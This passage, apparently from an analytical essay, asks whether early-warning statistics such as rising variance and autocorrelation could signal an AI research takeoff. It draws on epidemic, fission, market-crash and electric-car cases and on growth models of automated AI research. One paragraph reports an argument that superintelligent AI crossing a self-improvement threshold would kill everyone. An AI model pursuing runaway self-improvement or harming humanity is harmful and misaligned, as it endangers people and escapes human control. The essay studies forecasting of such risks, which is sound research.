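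Dablander and colleagues checked this explanation by simulating a COVID-like infection in a million people. They set R0 at 3, cut Rt to 0.5 within 25 days, held it there and then raised it steadily to 1. When they held Rt at 0.5 for 200 days, variance and autocorrelation rose before the second wave and did not rise in comparison runs without one. When they held it there for only 50 days, both indicators fell at first, whether or not a second wave followed. Variance then rose slightly before a second wave, but autocorrelation did not.

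A drop in the indicators is therefore no more useful as a warning than a rise. Even in the most realistic simulations, where Rt stayed low for 25 days and returned to 1 within 50, the average number of cases distinguished runs with another wave coming from runs without one, because it fell less when a wave was coming. But an observer with one country's record doesn't know how far cases would have fallen without one. The standard test, which looks for a significant rise, detected almost none of the approaching waves.

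Dablander and colleagues used case reports without adjustment, although changes in testing could have affected them. The periods they chose otherwise favored the indicators, leaving out the steepest part of the decline and including data from after Rt had passed 1. Other researchers are more hopeful about the indicators. Southall and colleagues list four early studies of COVID-19 data in which indicators rose, and Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025), in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, argue that evidence is growing that such signals can improve responses to rising or falling case numbers.

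The COVID-19 case did not meet one of the three conditions given at the outset, slow change, so the result is not evidence that infections lack critical slowing down. AI research could easily fail the same condition, because it is still responding to large additions of chips and researchers, and loop strength could rise before the effects of earlier additions have settled. Dablander and colleagues suggest that estimating Rt directly, and forecasting when it will pass 1, may be about as easy as using the indicators and more reliable. The equivalent for AI is to estimate loop strength directly, as Cunningham and colleagues tried to do.

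### Neutrons and the fission analogy

The average number of neutrons in a nuclear pile, an early type of reactor, obeys the same equation as the average number of infections. Suppose an outside source supplies S neutrons per second. Each neutron lasts for an average time L before it escapes or an atom absorbs it, and it causes the release of q new neutrons on average. If N is the average number of neutrons in the pile,

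dN/dt = S − (1 − q)N/L.

This is the infection equation with S in place of z, 1/L in place of γ and q in place of R0. It leaves out the small share of neutrons that fission products release after a delay. For q below 1, the number of neutrons, N, settles at SL/(1 − q) and the correlation time is L/(1 − q). Both grow without limit as q approaches 1. 1/N falls linearly to zero at q = 1, so someone who changed q in known steps could extrapolate to the threshold without crossing it.

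A well-known version of the analogy with AI comes from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The site's page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* starts from the steady growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, and argues that steady growth does not guarantee a tame result. Adding a little uranium moves the neutron multiplication factor smoothly from just below one to just above it, and a reaction that would have died out then runs away, even though the physics of each collision has not changed.

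The site suggests that AI could have a threshold of this kind, possibly where AI systems can build smarter ones. Its main evidence that intelligence has thresholds is that human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but similar in structure. It concludes that nobody knows how close AI is to such a point and that "we're flying blind". That conclusion doesn't follow from the fission analogy alone, because in a pile with a steady outside source of neutrons, the neutron number and the correlation time both indicate how close the threshold is. The site doesn't mention such a source, and without one a pile below the threshold would soon have no neutrons to count.

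For AI research to give the same warning, outside inputs would have to act like the neutron source, adding improvements at a constant rate to those the loop produces. Human researchers would have to contribute the same number of improvements each month however good their AI tools were. If they contributed twice as many, the total would double with no change in loop strength, just as doubling S doubles N. AI companies have been adding researchers and chips for years, so a rising total doesn't by itself show that the loop is getting stronger, as a rising neutron count would with a constant source. An improvement would also have to stop producing further improvements after a while, as a patient stops infecting others or a neutron disappears, but a better algorithm can stay in use for years. If researchers and chips multiply what AI systems contribute instead of adding to it, the total may have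 no steady level below the threshold, and the formulas for the infection no longer apply.

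## Stock bubbles and electric-car sales

Researchers have applied early-warning indicators to share prices and to the market for electric cars. Both grow over long periods, as AI capability does, and growth alone can make the indicators rise.

### How growth imitates slowing

If a series grows exponentially with independent random noise of 10% around its trend, its standard deviation is 10 at a level of 100 and 100 at a level of 1,000. The variance grows with the square of the level, so this tenfold rise increases it a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000. In a system with a steady level and constant shocks, the formula s²/(2m) would imply that the recovery rate had fallen by 99%. But recovery has not slowed in this series, because every deviation is gone by the next observation.

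Growth also raises the autocorrelation. Early values lie below the record's average and late values lie above it, so neighbouring values are similar. Over the tenfold rise, the correlation between successive values is about 0.97, even though the correlation between successive deviations from the trend is zero.

Taking logarithms can keep growth alone from raising the variance. A 10% deviation changes the natural logarithm by about 0.1 at any level, so the variance around the trend stays near 0.01. The correction is right only if the noise grows with the level for reasons unrelated to recovery. In the infection model, the noise grows because the threshold is approaching, so taking logarithms would erase the signal. If the noise has a fixed absolute size, as some measurement errors do, a tenfold rise in the level cuts the variance of the logarithm to a hundredth of its earlier value, which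 could hide real slowing.

Taking logarithms doesn't remove the trend. With the same 10% noise, the correlation between successive logarithms is 0.07 in a window where the series grows by 10%, 0.80 where it doubles and 0.98 where it grows tenfold. An observer who didn't remove the trend would see autocorrelation climb towards 1 as growth sped up, and could mistake an acceleration already under way for an early warning of one.

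Most researchers remove the trend by subtracting a smoothed version of the series, and the amount of smoothing affects the result. If a system's correlation time rises from 5 days to 50 while the shocks stay the same size, its true variance rises tenfold. If researchers subtract a centred 25-day moving average, the variance of the remainder rises only 1.4-fold, because the average follows the slow deviations and subtracting it removes them along with the trend. With a 500-day average, the variance rises eightfold, but more of any bend in the trend stays in the data.

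Fitting a trend that is too rigid can create a false signal. If growth speeds up steadily from 1% to 3% per observation over 100 observations, a straight line fitted to the logarithms leaves a slow curve in the residuals. With independent 10% noise, this curve raises the correlation between successive residuals from zero to about 0.36. Anyone looking for signs of takeoff would face this problem, since the trend in AI capability may itself be bending upwards.

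### Market crashes

Scheffer and colleagues had suggested that financial crashes might be critical transitions, sudden changes at a bifurcation. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, tested this on three American indices (the Dow Jones, the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ) and two European ones (the German DAX and the British FTSE). They studied the crashes of 2000 and 2008 in all five indices, the 1987 crash in the American ones, and the 1929 crash in the Dow Jones.

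For each crash, they took about four years of daily closing prices, ending when the index peaked, and subtracted a smooth trend. They then calculated the indicators in 500-day windows and measured how steadily each one rose over the last 250 days. Autocorrelation showed little or no upward trend before any of the crashes. Variance generally rose strongly, though the statistical support was weaker for the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ than for the Dow Jones. They repeated the calculation with more than a million combinations of settings and got similar results. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, they found 16 episodes of strongly rising variance, seven of which did not occur near a known crisis.

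Guttal and colleagues concluded that crashes happen far from a bifurcation, when growing shocks push the market out of a stable state. Such shocks raise the variance but leave the autocorrelation unchanged.

Rising prices could produce the same pattern. Guttal and colleagues describe subtracting a trend from the prices but not taking logarithms, so if an index doubled while its percentage fluctuations stayed the same, its variance would quadruple. Their own results suggest that this matters, because they also calculated volatility, the variance of daily percentage returns, which doesn't depend on the level of the index. Volatility did not rise consistently before the 1987 crash in the NASDAQ, or before the 2000 crash in the Dow Jones and the S&P 500.

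Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, did take logarithms. They examined the last 200 and the last 500 trading days before four crises, calculating the indicators in windows half as long. For 2008, they also used the TED spread, a measure of perceived credit risk, and the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility. Their trends in autocorrelation, measured by Kendall's τ, often changed sign with the length of the record:

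| Crisis | Series | Trend over 200 days | p-value | Trend over 500 days | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | S&P 500 | 0.78 | 0.045 | −0.57 | 0.84 |
| 1997 | Hang Seng | −0.29 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 2000 | NASDAQ | −0.67 | 0.90 | −0.56 | 0.83 |
| 2008 | S&P 500 | −0.64 | 0.87 | −0.56 | 0.83 |
| 2008 | TED spread | 0.49 | 0.19 | −0.38 | 0.70 |
| 2008 | VIX | −0.60 | 0.87 | −0.51 | 0.83 |

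Each p-value is the share of artificial price records with a trend at least as high as the one in the real data. Diks and colleagues made these records by drawing daily returns at random from the real data and adding them up.

They read the 1987 result as evidence of slowing, and it held for a wide range of window lengths and smoothing bandwidths in the 200-day record. But they calculated 36 p-values, for three indicators, six series and two record lengths. Two were below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. One was the 1987 result, and the other came from an indicator called mutual information and disappeared when they corrected for a change in the shape of the data.

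Diks and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of slowing. Traders respond to warnings, so a warning might cause a panic. More fundamentally, economists usually model the logarithm of a share's underlying value as a random walk, in which every shock is permanent. A random walk has no level to return to, so its recovery rate is always zero and cannot fall as a crash approaches.

Removing the trend hides this, because any series fluctuates around its own moving average. For a random walk with shocks of size s, subtracting a centred moving average of width w, which the researcher chooses, leaves a variance of about s²w/12. This variance depends only on s and w, while the autocorrelation depends only on w and the interval between observations. Larger shocks would therefore raise the variance but not the autocorrelation, even in a market with no stable state to lose, and this is the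 pattern Guttal and colleagues found.

Some researchers still regard crashes as critical transitions. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* describes a search for warnings in the changing structure of financial networks instead of in a single price series.

### Interest in electric cars

Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, looked for slowing before a change they wanted, the switch from petrol and diesel cars to electric ones. They calculated the daily share of advert views that went to battery-electric cars on Auto Trader, Britain's largest car-selling website, from January 2018 to July 2023. About 94% of the adverts were for used cars.

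The share rose overall, with five sharp spikes. Two followed government announcements in February and November 2020 about banning sales of new petrol cars. The others came during a fuel shortage in September 2021 and fuel-price rises in March and June 2022. After each spike, Boulton and colleagues counted the days until the share had fallen 75% of the way back. This return time increased more than sixfold between November 2020 and June 2022. They also removed a smooth trend and measured autocorrelation (τ = 0.76) and variance (τ = 0.89) in two-year windows, and both rose significantly. They concluded that interest in petrol and diesel cars was becoming less resilient, and that some price ranges might already have passed a tipping point.

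The variance is the weakest part of this evidence, because Boulton and colleagues don't describe taking logarithms or otherwise correcting for electric cars' rising share of views. Electric cars rose from 0.9% of Auto Trader enquiries in 2019 to 7% in 2023. If their share of views grew by the same factor, and its fluctuations stayed the same size relative to the share, the variance would have risen about 60-fold without any critical slowing down.

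The return times may also have been longer because the causes lasted longer. An announcement is news for a few days, but high fuel prices can last for weeks, which may have kept views high in 2022. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring the relative return controls for differences between the events, but it corrects for the size of a shock, not its duration.

The rise in autocorrelation is harder to dismiss. It persisted across a range of smoothing settings, including some that removed the spikes better. Its statistical significance is less secure. Boulton and colleagues compared the trend with those in randomly shuffled data, which have no memory from one day to the next. A better comparison would be a series with constant memory, which can produce larger trends by chance. The record also covers fewer than three separate two-year windows. In the paper's published review, the referee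 Lennart Baumgärtner raised both the shuffling and the overlap between windows. Boulton and colleagues replied that they had removed the memory on purpose, to see which trends could arise by chance, and had varied the window length.

### Was there a stable state to lose?

Boulton and colleagues accept that the indicators can rise for other reasons and that a claim of tipping needs independent evidence. Their evidence comes from Norway, where electric cars have already displaced petrol and diesel in new sales. In the review, they argued more fully that petrol cars came to dominate in the early 1900s after a period of coexisting with steam and electric cars, and that electric cars now benefit from similar feedbacks: production gets cheaper with scale, buyers influence one another, and more cars justify more chargers. Drivers, manufacturers and fuel suppliers also have reasons not to switch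 until others do, which could keep either petrol or electric cars dominant.

These are good reasons to think two stable states are possible, but they don't establish that the British market had them. Norway's sales followed an S-curve, a path that starts slowly, steepens and levels off. A new product can follow one without any earlier state losing stability, if each buyer attracts more than one other from the start. Another referee, Gianluca Grimalda, wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to expect a switch on this evidence, and pointed out that a car market might have a continuous range of equilibria. The authors agreed that they had not firmly established a tipping point. By contrast, the yeast team measured both the stable and the unstable state.

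The infection model allows a more favourable interpretation. If enthusiasts buy electric cars regardless of what others do, they act like imported cases. Falling prices could then raise the number of further buyers that each buyer attracts from below 1 to above 1. Recovery would slow as that number approached 1, and this slowing could make the indicators rise. To test this, someone would have to check whether electric-car sales fall back towards a steady level after a temporary boost. Advert views did fall back after each spike, but towards a level that kept rising, and looking at an advert is a much smaller commitment than buying a car.

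Later sales don't settle the matter. *Personal preference or system role?* puts battery-electric cars at 26.2% of new British registrations in the first nine months of 2026, up from 16.5% of new sales in 2023. But a government mandate, with a target of 33% for 2026, was also pushing manufacturers to sell more of them. For used electric cars, *Second-Hand, In Demand?*, a page from the charging company char.gy, quotes industry figures showing that sales grew 57% in 2024, to 2.5% of the market. In July 2026, a dealer quoted by Broker News put growth at 45% over 12 months and then 32% in the first quarter of 2026. If these figures are comparable, percentage growth has been falling, which looks more like ordinary adoption than a sudden switch.

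In 2026, Jean-Francois Mercure, Timothy Lenton and colleagues made a larger claim in *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles*. They used sales data from 32 countries for 2016 to 2023 and concluded that Europe and China had passed a tipping point, according to newmobility.news' *The point of no return* (2026). Lenton told CIR Magazine, in *Europe and China hit 'tipping point' in shift to EVs*, that the study showed early signals "for the first time in market data". Boulton and colleagues say this companion study looked for critical slowing down in the market share of petrol and diesel cars.

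Using the petrol and diesel share doesn't avoid the level problem. If nearly all other sales are electric, the two shares add up to almost 100% and have almost the same variance, so the variance of the petrol and diesel share also rises as electric sales grow. Taking logarithms wouldn't help much, because the logarithm of a share near 100% is almost a straight-line function of the share.

Researchers in this field also use "tipping point" for several events. Lenton describes uptake that becomes self-propelling, which is a growth threshold. Global Tipping Points' *Improving passenger transport with the transition to electric vehicles* (2023) uses the term for the date when electric cars cost no more than petrol ones. Neither event has to involve losing a stable state, so neither guarantees critical slowing down. The dates also vary, and Lam and Mercure (2022) had already said that the world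 "may have" crossed such a point.

### A test for explosive growth

Economists have a test designed for series that grow. It starts from the equation

y(t) = ρ·y(t−1) + shock.

If ρ is below 1, deviations die away, with a fraction ρ = exp(−mΔt) left after each interval, as given earlier. If ρ is 1, the series is a random walk. If ρ is above 1, deviations grow and the series is explosive. Early-warning indicators are meant to detect ρ rising towards 1, whereas this test assumes ρ = 1 and checks whether the data show a higher value. *Testing for explosive bubbles* (2022) explains that even a temporary explosive stretch counts.

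The version by Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015) can detect several such stretches in one record. For a given end date, an analyst takes windows with many starting dates. In each window, a regression estimates how strongly the change in y depends on y's previous value, and the analyst keeps the result most favourable to ρ > 1. If that result exceeds a critical value calculated from simulated random walks, the analyst counts the end date as part of an explosive episode. *Dissecting the dot-com bubble in the 1990s NASDAQ* (2022) explains that an earlier version, which always started its windows at the beginning of the record, could fail when there were several bubbles.

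For AI capability, the test would have to use logarithms to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. A series that grows by a constant 5% per period is explosive in its original units, with ρ = 1.05, but its logarithm rises by the same amount each period, which is consistent with ρ = 1 and a constant drift. If the logarithm has ρ = 1.05, the growth rate increases by 5% per period and doubles in about 14 periods.

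A positive result means acceleration has already begun, and the test needs time to detect it. With monthly data and ρ = 1.02, the growth rate takes almost three years to double. Analysts may also require an episode to last a minimum time. *The quest for explosive bubbles in the Indonesian Rupiah/US exchange rate* (2025) sets this minimum at a multiple of the logarithm of the number of observations, which is about five observations in a record of 100 if the multiple is 1.

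In finance, detecting an explosive rise late can still be useful because the crash comes afterward. But AI takeoff corresponds to the rise itself, so the test would give no advance warning. The test also doesn't identify what causes the rise. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which proposes using the test on AI-related shares, cautions that explosive prices can reflect explosive fundamentals. In AI, the cause might be chip purchases rather than the research loop.

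### Sornette's bubble curve

The physicist Didier Sornette tries to predict when a bubble will end by fitting a curve to the logarithm of the price:

log price = A + B(T − t)^p + D(T − t)^p · cos(ω·log(T − t) + φ).

T is the critical date, when the bubble should end. If B is negative and p lies between 0 and 1, growth accelerates as T approaches. If p = 0.5 and we ignore the cosine term, the growth rate doubles whenever the time left falls to a quarter of what it was. The cosine adds oscillations that get shorter as T approaches. Sornette attributes them to traders alternately imitating and trying to anticipate one another.

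*Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, by Runchey, proposes fitting this curve to METR's task-length measurements. Steady exponential growth corresponds to p = 1 with no oscillations, so a p clearly below 1 would indicate acceleration. Runchey mainly argues that the curve commits a forecaster to a date and a pattern that can turn out to be wrong. He speculates that AI companies might produce similar oscillations by alternating between racing to release models and pausing to raise money or review safety.

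Runchey does not fit the curve to METR's data, because he considers the series too short to estimate seven parameters. He also interprets T as the date when task length stops being finite. But in the formula, when p is between 0 and 1, the logarithm of task length reaches the finite value A at T, and only the growth rate becomes infinite.

The oscillations would take a long time to confirm. Sornette usually finds ω between about 6 and 8 for financial bubbles. At ω = 7, the time left before the critical date shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 with each cycle. An observer who began watching seven years before that date and waited for three full cycles would have less than six months left.

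## AI research as a growth equation

Economists described research with growth equations long before AI systems did any of it. Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which the pace of discovery depends on how much research people do and how much they have already discovered. The equation determines how research recovers from a disturbance, and therefore whether recovery slows as the loop strength k approaches 1.

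### The research equation

Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the training compute that developers need to reach a given level of capability. If they need a third as much as a year ago, A has tripled. With R for research effort and c for a constant, the equation is

dA/dt = c·R^a·A^(1−b).

The exponent a measures the returns to effort. At a = 0.5, four times as much effort doubles the pace of discovery. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 0, a fixed amount of effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth from the same effort. Rising difficulty is common outside AI too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more research labour over time to sustain the same rate of progress.

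Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = c·R^a·A^(−b). Taking logarithms and differentiating then gives

(1/g)·dg/dt = a·(growth rate of R) − b·g.

Cunningham and colleagues derive this equation and use it to estimate the returns to research. When g is steady, the left side is zero, so a/b equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Research effort grows partly because companies hire people and buy chips, and partly because better AI systems do more of the work. Suppose that R grows at the rate n + e·g, where n comes from outside inputs and e is the percentage by which effort rises when A rises by 1%. In the terms of Cunningham and colleagues, e is the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the response of research effort to capability. Substituting this growth rate and writing k = ae/b gives

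dg/dt = g·[an − b(1−k)g].

The threshold at k = 1 comes from their paper, but the substitution and the stability results that follow from it do not. In their paper, acceleration is self-sustaining if a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1% with outside inputs fixed. A 1% rise in A changes dA/dt by (1−b)% directly and by ae% through research effort. The total exceeds 1% when ae is greater than b, which is the same as k being greater than 1. The growth equation gives the same threshold. With n = 0, it becomes dg/dt = b(k−1)g², so growth speeds up only if k is above 1.

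### Steady growth without slowing

If n is positive and k is below 1, growth settles where the bracket is zero:

g* = an/(b(1−k)).

The slope of the right-hand side at this point is an − 2b(1−k)g* = −an. The recovery rate is therefore

m = an,

which does not contain k. A stronger loop raises the steady growth rate but does not change how quickly growth returns to it.

As an illustration, if a × n = 0.4 a year and b = 1, the steady growth rate is 0.4 a year without a loop, 0.8 at k = 0.5 and 4 at k = 0.9. Over a year, efficiency grows by factors of about 1.5, 2.2 and 55. The correlation time is 2.5 years in all three cases. The product a × n would be 0.4 if outside inputs tripled every year (n ≈ 1.1) and a were about 0.36. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental computing power have each tripled yearly, but the value of a is a guess.

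The recovery rate does not depend on k because a stronger loop (higher k) makes growth faster but reduces the share of growth lost after a lucky breakthrough in the same proportion. Suppose a breakthrough puts A about 10% ahead of its steady path. Further improvements are now harder to find, though the better AI systems partly make up for this, so growth falls by b(1−k) times 10%. That is 10% of a growth rate of 0.4 at k = 0, 5% of 0.8 at k = 0.5, and 1% of 4 at k = 0.9. In each case growth is lower by 0.04 a year, so the lead of about 0.1 in log A starts to shrink by 40% a year.

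This also means that a system without a steady level of A can still have a stable path. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a discrete-time model that includes a version of Jones's equation as a special case. If existing knowledge does not on balance reduce the output of new ideas, and returns diminish strongly enough, the economy approaches its steady growth path from any positive starting point. The paper also finds that growth can become unstable when existing knowledge makes new ideas much harder to find. Knowledge then rises above its path, new ideas fail to replace those that become obsolete, and knowledge falls below the path, which makes discovery easy again. This instability requires a large b(1−k), so it lies at the opposite end of the range from takeoff, where b(1−k) approaches zero.

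### What happens at k = 1

As k approaches 1, the steady growth rate increases without limit, and at k = 1 it no longer exists. This is a bifurcation in the broad sense, because a stable steady state disappears. But the state remains equally stable until it disappears, and it doesn't merge with an unstable state as it would at a fold.

The inverse of the growth rate makes this easier to see, because it obeys a linear equation:

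d(1/g)/dt = b(1−k) − an·(1/g).

The steady value of 1/g is b(1−k)/(an). It falls linearly as k rises and reaches zero at k = 1, much like the inverse of the neutron count in a nuclear pile. The pull towards it always has strength an. When k exceeds 1, the steady value is negative, which is impossible for a growing system, so the same pull takes 1/g down through zero, where the growth rate is infinite.

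If growth starts at g₀ and k is constant above 1, this takes a time of

(1/an)·ln(1 + an/(b(k−1)g₀)).

If growth has settled at 4 a year with k = 0.9 and k then jumps to 1.2, growth becomes infinite in the model after about one year, less than half a correlation time. If growth had settled at 0.8 a year with k = 0.5, it would become infinite about three years after a jump to 1.2.

No real system would follow the equation to infinity. Cunningham and colleagues expect k to change as research goes on, and they describe one way an acceleration could turn out to be a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose a training run needs two processes, and AI systems can reduce the computation required for only one of them. As that process requires less, the other comes to account for nearly all of the run's computation, and further gains from AI hardly matter. Such a spurt could still increase capability greatly,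 and there would have been no warning of it in the recovery rate.

The variance of g could still rise as k approaches 1, but only because fluctuations in g grow with its level, as they do in share prices and car adverts. Taking logarithms would remove that rise. Companies could also cause the same rise by buying chips faster while k stayed at zero.

The growth rate itself is more informative. In this model, raising k alone can speed up growth tenfold before acceleration becomes self-sustaining, so takeoff could be well under way below the threshold. But observers can't infer k from faster growth unless they also know an and b, because doubling n doubles steady growth, just as raising k from 0 to 0.5 does.

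### Slowing caused by outside inputs

The growth equation has the same form as the transcritical bifurcation, dx/dt = μx − x², with μ = an. The factor b(1−k) affects only the squared term, which sets the size of the steady growth rate. The model therefore has critical slowing down at an = 0, when outside inputs stop growing, not at k = 1.

Suppose k stays at 0.5 while companies cut back on hiring and chip purchases until an falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Steady growth drops from 0.8 to 0.2 a year, and the correlation time rises from 2.5 to 10 years. If the shocks don't change, the variance of log g quadruples. A researcher who treated rising variance and autocorrelation as signs of takeoff would mistake this slump in investment for a coming takeoff.

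### If k rises quickly

The cancellation between k and growth depends on growth having time to adjust. When it hasn't, a new deviation in log A starts to fade at the rate

b(1−k)g.

On the steady path, the recovery rate equals *an*. If k rises faster than g can follow, the rate is lower than *an*, and it reaches zero at k = 1. This is the only case with growing outside inputs in which approaching the threshold slows recovery in the equation.

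With the same values as before (an = 0.4, b = 1), let growth start at its steady rate for k = 0.5 and let k rise evenly to 1 over ten years:

| Years before k reaches 1 | k | Growth rate per year | Recovery rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| 2.5 | 0.875 | 1.6 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.3 | 0 |

The recovery rate halves about 2.5 years before the threshold, which is one correlation time. A slower rise in k would not give an earlier warning. Once the effect of the starting point has faded, the recovery rate is

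an·T/(T + 1/(an)),

where T is the time left until k reaches 1. It reaches half of an when T equals 1/(an), whatever the speed at which k rises. If k goes on rising at the same speed, growth becomes infinite about one correlation time after the threshold.

That is too short a time to measure the change. With a correlation time of 2.5 years, a ten-year record gives a variance estimate about as precise as one from four independent observations, with a typical error of around 70%. If b(1−k)g is the recovery rate throughout and the shocks stay the same size, the variance in this example has risen 1.6-fold when 2.5 years are left and 2.4-fold at the threshold. The growth rate has quadrupled by then, so the trend would be much easier to notice than the change in its fluctuations.

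If k rose by the same amount within one year, the variance would be only about a third higher when k reached 1, too small a change to detect in a single record.

### Fixed outside inputs

The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds outside inputs fixed, so the case n = 0 needs separate treatment. Eth and Davidson (2025) examine a similar case in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that AI systems have replaced human researchers and the stock of computer hardware is fixed, and ask whether better software alone could keep accelerating progress. If doubling software efficiency is equivalent to doubling research effort, then e = 1 and k = a/b.

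With n = 0, no positive steady growth rate exists unless k is exactly 1. For k below 1, growth fades as

g = g₀/(1 + b(1−k)g₀t).

A deviation in log A again fades at a rate of b(1−k)g. With b = 1 and a growth rate g of 0.8 a year, the correlation time is 2.5 years for k = 0.5, 12.5 years for k = 0.9 and 125 years for k = 0.99. Recovery therefore slows as k approaches 1, if the growth rate is held fixed. At k = 1, growth is constant and a lucky breakthrough permanently raises A above its previous path. If k is above 1, growth becomes infinite after 1/(b(k−1)g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. With k = 1.2, b = 1 and g₀ = 0.8, that takes about six years.

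However, recovery also slows when k doesn't move at all. As growth fades, b(1−k)g falls with it, and the correlation time works out as

1/(b(1−k)g₀) + t.

For any fixed k below 1, the correlation time grows by one year every year. With k at 0.5, for example, if the growth rate starts at 0.8, it falls to 0.16 after ten years, while the correlation time rises from 2.5 years to 12.5. The indicators would therefore signal takeoff even though the research programme was running out of ideas. An observer who also checked the growth rate would see it falling and could recognise the false alarm.

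Eth and Davidson expect hardware to keep growing, but hold it fixed to find out whether software alone could sustain an acceleration. This matters for early warning because k > 1 describes what would happen if companies stopped adding people and chips, while any record an observer could study comes from years when they were adding both. In those years the recovery rate is closer to an.

### More than one research sector

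A single equation for A leaves out chip design, chip production and the wider economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links several research sectors that can help one another, and adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive when the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

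One might expect slowing to return in a larger system, where the loops can reinforce one another. A small example, which is not theirs, suggests otherwise. Let two sectors grow at rates g₁ and g₂, each getting the same outside contribution of 0.4 a year and help of strength q from the other:

dg₁/dt = g₁(0.4 − g₁ + q·g₂)
dg₂/dt = g₂(0.4 − g₂ + q·g₁).

Both sectors settle at a growth rate of 0.4/(1−q), which becomes infinite at q = 1. If a shock moves both growth rates by the same amount, they return to this level at a rate of 0.4 for every q below 1. If it moves them in opposite directions, they return at a rate of 0.4(1+q)/(1−q), which increases as q approaches 1.

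If only the first sector gets an outside contribution, recovery is slower, but it still doesn't slow further as the system approaches the threshold. The lower of the two recovery rates is 0.17 at q = 0.5 and 0.20 at q = 0.9. With constant elasticities, the same cancellation occurs in larger networks. Near the threshold, the lowest recovery rate tends towards a weighted average of the outside contributions, so it would approach zero only if that average did.

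### Outside work that adds a constant amount

Slowing returns if outside work adds to the loop's output instead of multiplying it. Suppose that outside work contributes a constant growth rate h, and that each unit of progress brings about k further units, on average after a time L. Then

dg/dt = [h − (1−k)g]/L.

This is the equation for an infection with imported cases, with growth in place of the number infected. Growth settles at h/(1−k). After a disturbance, it returns to that level at the rate (1−k)/L, which falls to zero as k rises to 1.

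With h = 0.4 a year, this loop has exactly the same steady growth rates as the multiplying one. If L is three months, the length of Forethought's research cycle, the correlation times are very different:

| k | Steady growth rate per year, both models | Correlation time if outside inputs multiply | Correlation time if outside work adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 years | 6 months |
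| 0.9 | 4 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.99 | 40 | 2.5 years | 25 years |

The two models give the same steady growth rates, but their predictions about fluctuations differ completely. The difference comes from an assumption about what human researchers and purchased chips do, not from loop strength.

The two models also behave differently after the threshold. If k jumps from 0.9 to 1.2, growth in the adding model first doubles in about eight months, then about every ten months, but never becomes infinite. In this model, an approach to k = 1 would give more warning, and the growth that followed would be less abrupt.

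### Which assumption fits AI research

Multiplication fits better than addition, mainly because of how AI systems use chips. Cunningham and colleagues measure the effective number of AI researchers as the compute available to run them multiplied by their capability raised to a power. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, however capable each one is, so buying chips adds more to research when the AI systems are better, whereas in the adding model it would add the same amount regardless. Better tools should also raise what a human researcher gets done in a month, though how much has to be measured.

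The historical trend supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues describe past algorithmic progress as smooth and steady, at about threefold a year, in a period when they take research effort to have tripled yearly as well. If outside work simply added growth in proportion to its size, effort on that scale should have made the growth rate rise steeply. In Jones's equation, steadily multiplying effort produces steady growth because the extra researchers make up for the rising difficulty.

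A critic could object that AI systems may come to replace human researchers, in which case their work adds to human work. That addition would occur within R, which differs from adding a constant amount to growth. Suppose AI systems do a share s of all research effort and people do the rest, while staff and chips both grow at the rate n. Human effort then grows at n and AI effort at n + e·g, so total effort grows at n + s·e·g. Loop strength becomes s·a·e/b and rises as AI systems take over more of the work. The outside part of effort growth is still n, and if s changes slowly, the recovery rate is still a·n.

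The result changes if the number of chips is fixed. Human effort is then the only part of research effort whose growth comes from outside the feedback loop. It contributes (1−s)n to the growth of total effort, and the recovery rate becomes a(1−s)n. This rate is halved when AI systems do half the research and is 90% lower when they do nine tenths of it. Slower recovery would therefore accompany the automation of research in this case, but AI companies have been adding chips, not holding the number fixed. The slowing would also depend on automation itself, and could appear whether or not the loop's strength exceeded 1.

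Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a different objection, which is that in Jones's form of the equation enough effort can produce progress at any speed. In his example, a robot factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because they have to identify, build and test each change before starting the next. He proposes that useful research effort is limited either by the total effort available or by the technology for dividing work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer.

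If that technology improves as fast as research effort grows, his limit makes no difference. If it improves more slowly, but still fast enough to outpace rising difficulty, growth still explodes, but later. If it only keeps up with rising difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In the notation used here, the last case is k = 1 with n = 0.

Trammell thinks a shortage of research effort has usually been the tighter limit so far, which would make Jones's equation a fair description of the past. After automation, the tighter limit could become the ability to divide and coordinate that effort. More chips would then do little for research, and n would include only outside improvements in that ability. If those improvements were slow, the product an would fall and recovery would slow because of this new bottleneck. This could happen while k was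 falling.

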